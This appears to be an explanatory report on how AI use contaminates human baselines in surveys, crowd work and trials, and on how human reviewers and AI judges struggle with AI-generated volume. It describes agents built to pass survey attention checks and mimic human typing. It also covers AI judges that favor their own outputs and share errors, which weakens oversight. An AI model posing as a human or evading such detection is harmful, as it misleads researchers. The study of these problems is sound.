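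Ratings can shift in the same way. Suppose people are evenly split between two models' answers, while a chatbot picks the first model's answer 70% of the time. If 40% of the raters copy the chatbot, the first model wins 58% of the comparisons instead of 50%.

### Crowd workers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use by crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarize a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries written by ChatGPT. It labeled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for the higher figure is 31% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, because it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed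 without pasting anything.

A month later, a similar classifier flagged as AI-written about a third of 168 summaries by workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In the paper's second, larger experiment, the flagged summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the others did (40% against 31%), but were also much more alike. Treating the mixed data as human would therefore have overstated the quality of human summaries and understated their variety.

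Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these rates are probably higher than in a typical survey. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

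The suspected AI users gave recognizably different answers from the other participants. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of them said "sphere" or "spherical", while most other participants said "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants.

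The suspected AI users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67% answering correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. Chatbots had no trouble with this question, so the suspected users may have clicked an answer themselves without reading. Including everyone would give a human baseline of about 85%, so contaminated samples can also make people look worse than they are. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms more than the use of AI.

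Many researchers have seen AI answers in their own data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those 44, 57% excluded such answers, while 14% kept at least some of them without special treatment. Nearly two-thirds considered unusually fast completion a sign of AI use. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study, however, took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though this difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used AI for some of their own answers.

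There seem to be no published figures on how often the paid specialists who rate models' answers use AI to do it. The data company Mercor hired tens of thousands of contractors in 2025 after signing deals with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had caught some of them using AI to rate AI output (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*). Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, so they may cheat less than anonymous survey-takers. But AI use is harder to detect when a rater only clicks on the better answer, because there is no pasted text to find.

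### AI agents that pose as people

An AI agent can complete a survey alone, without a person going through it and pasting in a chatbot's answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent with OpenAI's model o4-mini. It adopts an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers, and types one letter at a time with occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions that researchers use to catch careless participants. One question told people to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. It also matched its answers to the education level of its invented identity, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% as one who had not finished high school.

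Westwood's experiment shows that such agents are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that the agent never had to keep an account on a real platform, where companies check identities and compare a participant's behavior across surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Prolific also funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The researchers suspect that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures. Westwood notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and objects that outsiders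 can't test its detection tool.

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also gave their survey to 211 people in person. Any failed test for AI in that group had to be a false alarm. Of 12 tests, only five caught many agents without flagging many real people. These five included instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person can't see, and an analysis of typing patterns. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on MTurk.

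The false-positive correction for web pages also works here. If the tests catch every agent, and online participants trigger false alarms at the same rate as people tested in person, the true share of agents is about 4% on Prolific [(6.0 − 2.4) ÷ (100 − 2.4)] and about 40% on MTurk. The true shares may be lower because people online sometimes fail the tests by pasting text or looking things up.

An expert who knew the tests built an agent that the tests never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. This kind of fraud loses money now, but it could become profitable if models become much cheaper to run.

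Agents can also change a survey's results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

| Source | Year of data or report | What counts as AI use | Prolific | MTurk |
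|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 2023 | Summary classified as AI-written | Not tested | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 2023 | Summary classified as AI-written | 33–35% | Not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | 2025 | Suspicious pasting or an admission | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Failing any of five tests for agents | 6% | 41% |

The table doesn't show that AI use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because the tasks and definitions differ. The tests for agents may also miss people who use a chatbot only to improve their own answers. MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its problems will matter less for future research than for data already collected.

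### Programmers who won't work without AI

Trials of AI's usefulness need people who will work without it. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI for each task on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR started a similar trial in August 2025, it had trouble finding people willing to accept the same random assignment. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers it surveyed held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

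Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the average saving is 27%. If the programmer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of a trial, the average saving on the remaining seven is 13%. The trial would measure less than half the true benefit, even though everyone followed the rules.

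The second trial had 57 participants. For the ten who had also taken part in the first, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, but regards the data as very weak evidence for how large. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept some people away. Some programmers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

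The same difficulty could affect METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed.

If a task takes eight hours by hand but experts secretly use AI and finish in five, a model that can only just complete the task gets a horizon of five hours and looks weaker than it is. If programmers are out of practice at working without AI and now need twelve hours, the same model looks stronger than it is. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure the best models, it would need longer tasks and new data on how long people take to complete them, but programmers who work without AI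 are now harder to recruit.

### When people pick up AI habits

People who do a task without AI may still have picked up AI's vocabulary. Spontaneous conversation can reveal this because speakers can't paste in generated text, whereas the spread of AI-typical words on web pages doesn't show it, since models wrote many of the pages. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The current version of their study covers 737,083 hours of unscripted talk up to April 2026.

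To estimate how often people would have used ChatGPT's favored words without ChatGPT, the researchers compared each word with a combination of neutral words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than predicted. The share was 9% higher than predicted in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and slightly lower in sports podcasts.

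Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024, and by early 2026 the word was 35% less common than predicted in the sample covering all subjects. By then, the press had made it well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words associated with AI writing, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common than predicted.

An experiment with 496 people suggests how such words spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed the pattern. Because each person's synonym was assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the experiment lasted only one session, and people also pick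 up words from one another.

The podcast evidence is less conclusive. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise of AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but notes that many were already becoming more common before 2022. Models may have picked up a trend and amplified it. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in various earlier months, and found no similar acceleration. Even so, something else could have changed around the time of ChatGPT's release, and podcast hosts and guests aren't typical speakers.

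Yakura and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor against model collapse. A person who says "meticulous" more often can still write about rare facts and unusual experiences. The more immediate effect is on measurement. As people's writing becomes more like a model's, detectors will wrongly flag more of it, so estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated will be too high if they assume a constant error rate.

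### Keeping human data human

Researchers can ask people not to use AI. In the larger Prolific experiment, with 720 workers, a direct request lowered estimated AI use from 28% to 24%. It fell to 16% when the researchers also blocked pasting or showed the text as an image. But among workers who apparently wrote their own summaries, those who had received the request included fewer key terms, so asking people not to use AI can also lower the human baseline.

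Preventing participants from pasting text had worse side effects on MTurk. When Xu and Malkin tried it, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data was also missing from 14% of responses, perhaps because participants had tampered with the recording program.

Keystroke records are more useful for finding AI answers than for preventing them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, typing patterns were the best single test, flagging 37% of MTurk respondents and nobody who took the survey in person. Keystroke records work best if researchers leave pasting enabled, because a pasted answer is one of the clearest signs of AI use. They may not reveal when someone reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in.

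Supervision can prevent this. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) suggest having participants answer aloud on video calls, which they consider the most reliable method, though labor-intensive. Supervising 100 people one at a time would take about 17 hours for a ten-minute survey and 800 hours for an eight-hour programming task.

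Baselines from before ChatGPT need no such precautions, but they exist only for old tasks, and researchers often recorded too little for others to repeat them under the same conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well models understand images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the participants and only one stated the screen resolution.

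### A person with AI as the standard

Evaluators could instead let everyone use AI openly and record which model they used. According to a summary in *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues for testing such teams. These tests are useful in practice because, when many professionals refuse to give up AI, employers are often choosing between a person with AI and AI alone.

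People working with AI don't always do better than the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzes 8,723 judgments by clinicians in six medical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but worse than the model alone. Without the model-only comparison, the results would have shown that AI helps clinicians, but not that assisted clinicians did worse than the model. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so their earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

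*CentaurEval* (2025) found the reverse in programming. People alone solved 18.9% of the tasks, AI alone 0.7%, and people with AI 31.1%. But its designers had chosen tasks that AI could hardly ever solve alone, so the test could not have shown that the programmers were unnecessary. To find out whether a person, a model or a team should do a job, evaluators need to measure all three on the same tasks, without picking those tasks because the model fails at them.

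An assisted baseline also changes with every new model. If a model's score rises from 70% to 80% while people using it improve from 80% to 90%, the gap stays at 10 points and the comparison doesn't show the model's progress. Tracking progress therefore still requires unaided baselines. They also matter for oversight, because a reviewer who can judge a model's answer only with that model's help is not an independent check on it.

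## Can human reviewers and AI judges keep up with the volume?

In several fields, people can no longer check AI-assisted work as fast as it arrives, even though much of it is good. AI judges are cheap enough to run on everything, but different judges tend to make the same mistakes, and they do badly on questions that call for expert judgment. Volume isn't a problem when a computer can check the whole answer, as with a formal proof, but most work can't be checked that way.

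### A conference with twice as many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In early November 2026, its public list for the 2027 meeting had 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that "make progress on or solve important open problems" without understanding the problem or the field. The program committee, which selects papers, also expects many more mediocre papers.

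The committee has 99 members and about three months to decide. If three members read each of the 1,665 papers, each member would read about 50, or four a week. With 800 papers, each would read 24. Members can pass papers on to outside reviewers, but those reviewers are busy with other conferences that are growing too. SODA received 50% more papers than the year before, and ITCS 66% more. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

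STOC now limits each author to five papers and publishes every submission under its authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and the videos were due two weeks after the papers, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665.

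The videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, but reviewers don't have to watch them. The video requirement probably helps most by making authors put some effort into each submission. A video can also reveal that an author doesn't understand the paper, but a good talk doesn't show that the proof is right.

Other institutions are also limiting submissions. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) begins by describing how AI has made papers easier to write. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows each author to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference, which ties the number of papers more closely to the number of people qualified to review them.

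### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers have responded to the workload by letting a model write their reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025), Pangram, which sells the detector it used, classified about a fifth of roughly 76,000 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The result doesn't show how carefully the reviewers read the papers, since some may have made their own notes and had a model write them up.

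AI-assisted reviews may be more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from which reviewers used it.

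The pressure to use AI for reviewing is likely to grow. ICLR papers received about four reviews each in the 2026 round, and at that rate 60,000 submissions would need 240,000 reviews.

STOC lets reviewers use AI models, for example to check proofs and look up earlier work, but expects them to disclose this and to judge the paper themselves. For its 2026 conference, STOC also offered authors AI feedback before they submitted, partly to help them find technical mistakes. Such feedback may be a better use of AI than writing reviews, because authors can check each suggested correction and reviewers then receive papers with fewer errors.

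### Security reports: from junk to overload

Curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. During 2025 and early 2026, its small team received many AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a slide deck by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, shows one that described a crash in a function curl doesn't have. On February 1, 2026, the team stopped paying rewards for reports.

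The junk then nearly disappeared, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began. Better models are probably the main reason for the change. Models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

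Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. According to Stenberg's slides, the work takes hours to days per report. The team has to confirm the problem, decide how serious it is, find out when it arose, and write a fix and a public notice. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he spent almost all his days on them. In October, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) described a period of about ten reports a day. At three hours each, ten reports a day would require nearly four people working full time.

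The team has tried several ways to cope:

- **A month off.** It accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg recounts in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that the maintainers recovered and had time for other work.
- **Public handling.** Since October 26, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.
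- **A limit on code changes.** Each contributor can have only two proposed changes open at once. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have written.

Ignoring AI reports would be dangerous. One of them led the curl team to bring forward its October release, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One of these was high-severity, only the third such vulnerability curl had published since 2021. Anthropic had found it, according to Stenberg's newsletter of November 14, 2026.

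That discovery persuaded Stenberg to enroll curl in Anthropic's free scanning service. On November 5, the service sent 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

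The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, although the scanner was usually wrong about how important they were. Part of the disagreement arose because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. Many of the bugs were also unlikely ever to affect anyone, so even a correct report could be a poor use of a maintainer's time.

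### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

Other projects face the same shortage of people. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in free software. The figures for November 2, 2026, were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
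| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The firms reviewed only 17% of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without this review, so the maintainers had to check them.

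VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866. Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes is higher because it includes every known fix, regardless of its status in the ledger. By these counts, maintainers have fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws.

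The share is low partly because the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, which left many maintainers little time to respond. VulnCheck also sells its own vulnerability data. Still, people also had to spend time identifying the ledger's 1,654 duplicates.

In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and a team could review only the most serious findings, but even the 1,000 rated high-severity would take 500 hours at that rate.

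### Can AI judges do the checking?

If models produce too much for people to check, other models can check it. This works well when the AI judge points out a specific problem that somebody can confirm. The curl team uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to check proposed code changes, and the tools regularly catch bugs. Many AI-written security reports now include a small program that triggers the flaw, which a maintainer can run to confirm the report. An AI judge's approval is harder to use, because it gives people nothing specific to confirm.

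AI judges also have biases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing favored it more.

Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions even if their errors were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the paper's similarity measure counts only agreement beyond what accuracy explains. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

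*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

One likely reason is that developers train on much of the same web text. AI output could make this worse, because models that learn from one another's text can pick up the same errors. No one seems to have directly measured how much AI output contributes.

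### Why a second judge may add little

Suppose 100 papers contain a serious error, and an AI judge misses the error in 20 of them. If a second judge also misses 20%, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, both will miss the error in only about 4 papers (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

Now suppose that the judges' mistakes have a correlation of 0.8. The share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16.8%

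The first 0.8 in the second term is the correlation, and the other is the share of errors that a judge catches. The second judge reduces the number of missed errors from 20 to about 17. More judges of the same kind would hardly help. If the judges' errors are correlated because they all share a blind spot that covers 16 of the papers, even a hundred judges would miss those 16.

A less accurate checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes differ from the AI judge's. If the judge misses 20 errors, a person who independently misses 30% of errors would miss about 6 of those 20. Much of that benefit could disappear if the person relied on a model similar to the judge.

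The correlation of 0.8 is only an example, and the real figure will vary with the task and the models. But it shows why agreement between AI judges can be misleading, since approval from two judges may be little more evidence than approval from one.

### Judging research proposals

AI judges have particular trouble when there is no answer to look up or test to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge ideas for AI safety research. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random choice.

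With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the best model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance. Picking the best of several models also tends to inflate the score. The task is hard for people too. Going by the human figure, they would disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

Newer models did no better. In November, Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly under 50% could easily be bad luck on a test this small. But there is no sign that general progress in AI has improved the kind of judgment that conferences and safety teams need most when proposals become easy to write.

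### Where volume doesn't matter

Mathematical proofs can be hard to check, even for experts. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on a lot of computer code. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations.

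Hales and 21 colleagues then rewrote the proof in a language that a computer can check, and described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). A checking program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A longer proof takes more computing time, but it requires no more trust and hardly any more human attention.

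People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on. If a definition of "prime number" accidentally includes 1, the computer may correctly verify a theorem about the wrong numbers. People also have to decide whether the result matters. A machine-checked proof would settle whether a STOC paper is correct, but not whether it deserves a place at the conference or whether its authors can explain it.

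Ordinary software tests are automatic too, but much less thorough than a proof. History articles, diagnoses and safety proposals often have no automatic check.

### Checking against an AI-written web

When no automatic check exists, people and AI judges often look up the facts online, where AI text is now common. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how such text affects a system that searches for pages and writes an answer from them.

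The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. A small, cheap model then wrote 20 articles per question by combining material from those ten pages, in the style of websites that compete for search traffic. The researchers added the articles one at a time, until AI articles made up 67% of the pages for each question. They tested two ranking methods: a standard formula that ranks pages by matching words, and a language model that ranks them by meaning.

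| AI share of available pages | AI share of top ten, word matching | AI share of top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

Both methods favored the AI articles, but the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with word matching and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. The AI articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), probably because each article combined several of those pages.

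The articles lose independence because all 20 on a question came from the same ten pages. If several give the same date, they may all have copied it from one source. A fact-checker who counts each agreeing page as separate confirmation would make the same mistake as someone who counts correlated judges as independent. Accuracy can stay level while independence falls, so an accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

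Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately false details. When these made up 67% of the pool, they took up 19% of the top ten results with word matching and less than 0.1% with the language model. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy with word matching fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%, which could be chance. So even a cheap model can be good at avoiding misleading pages, though these articles were written without the original pages and may have been easier to spot than a subtle error in an otherwise good article.

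The experiment used a closed collection of pages, whereas a real search engine also uses factors such as a site's reputation. The model that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, but it compared the answers with human-approved ones, which limits the effect of any shared errors. Somebody checking a new claim on the web has no approved answer to compare it with.
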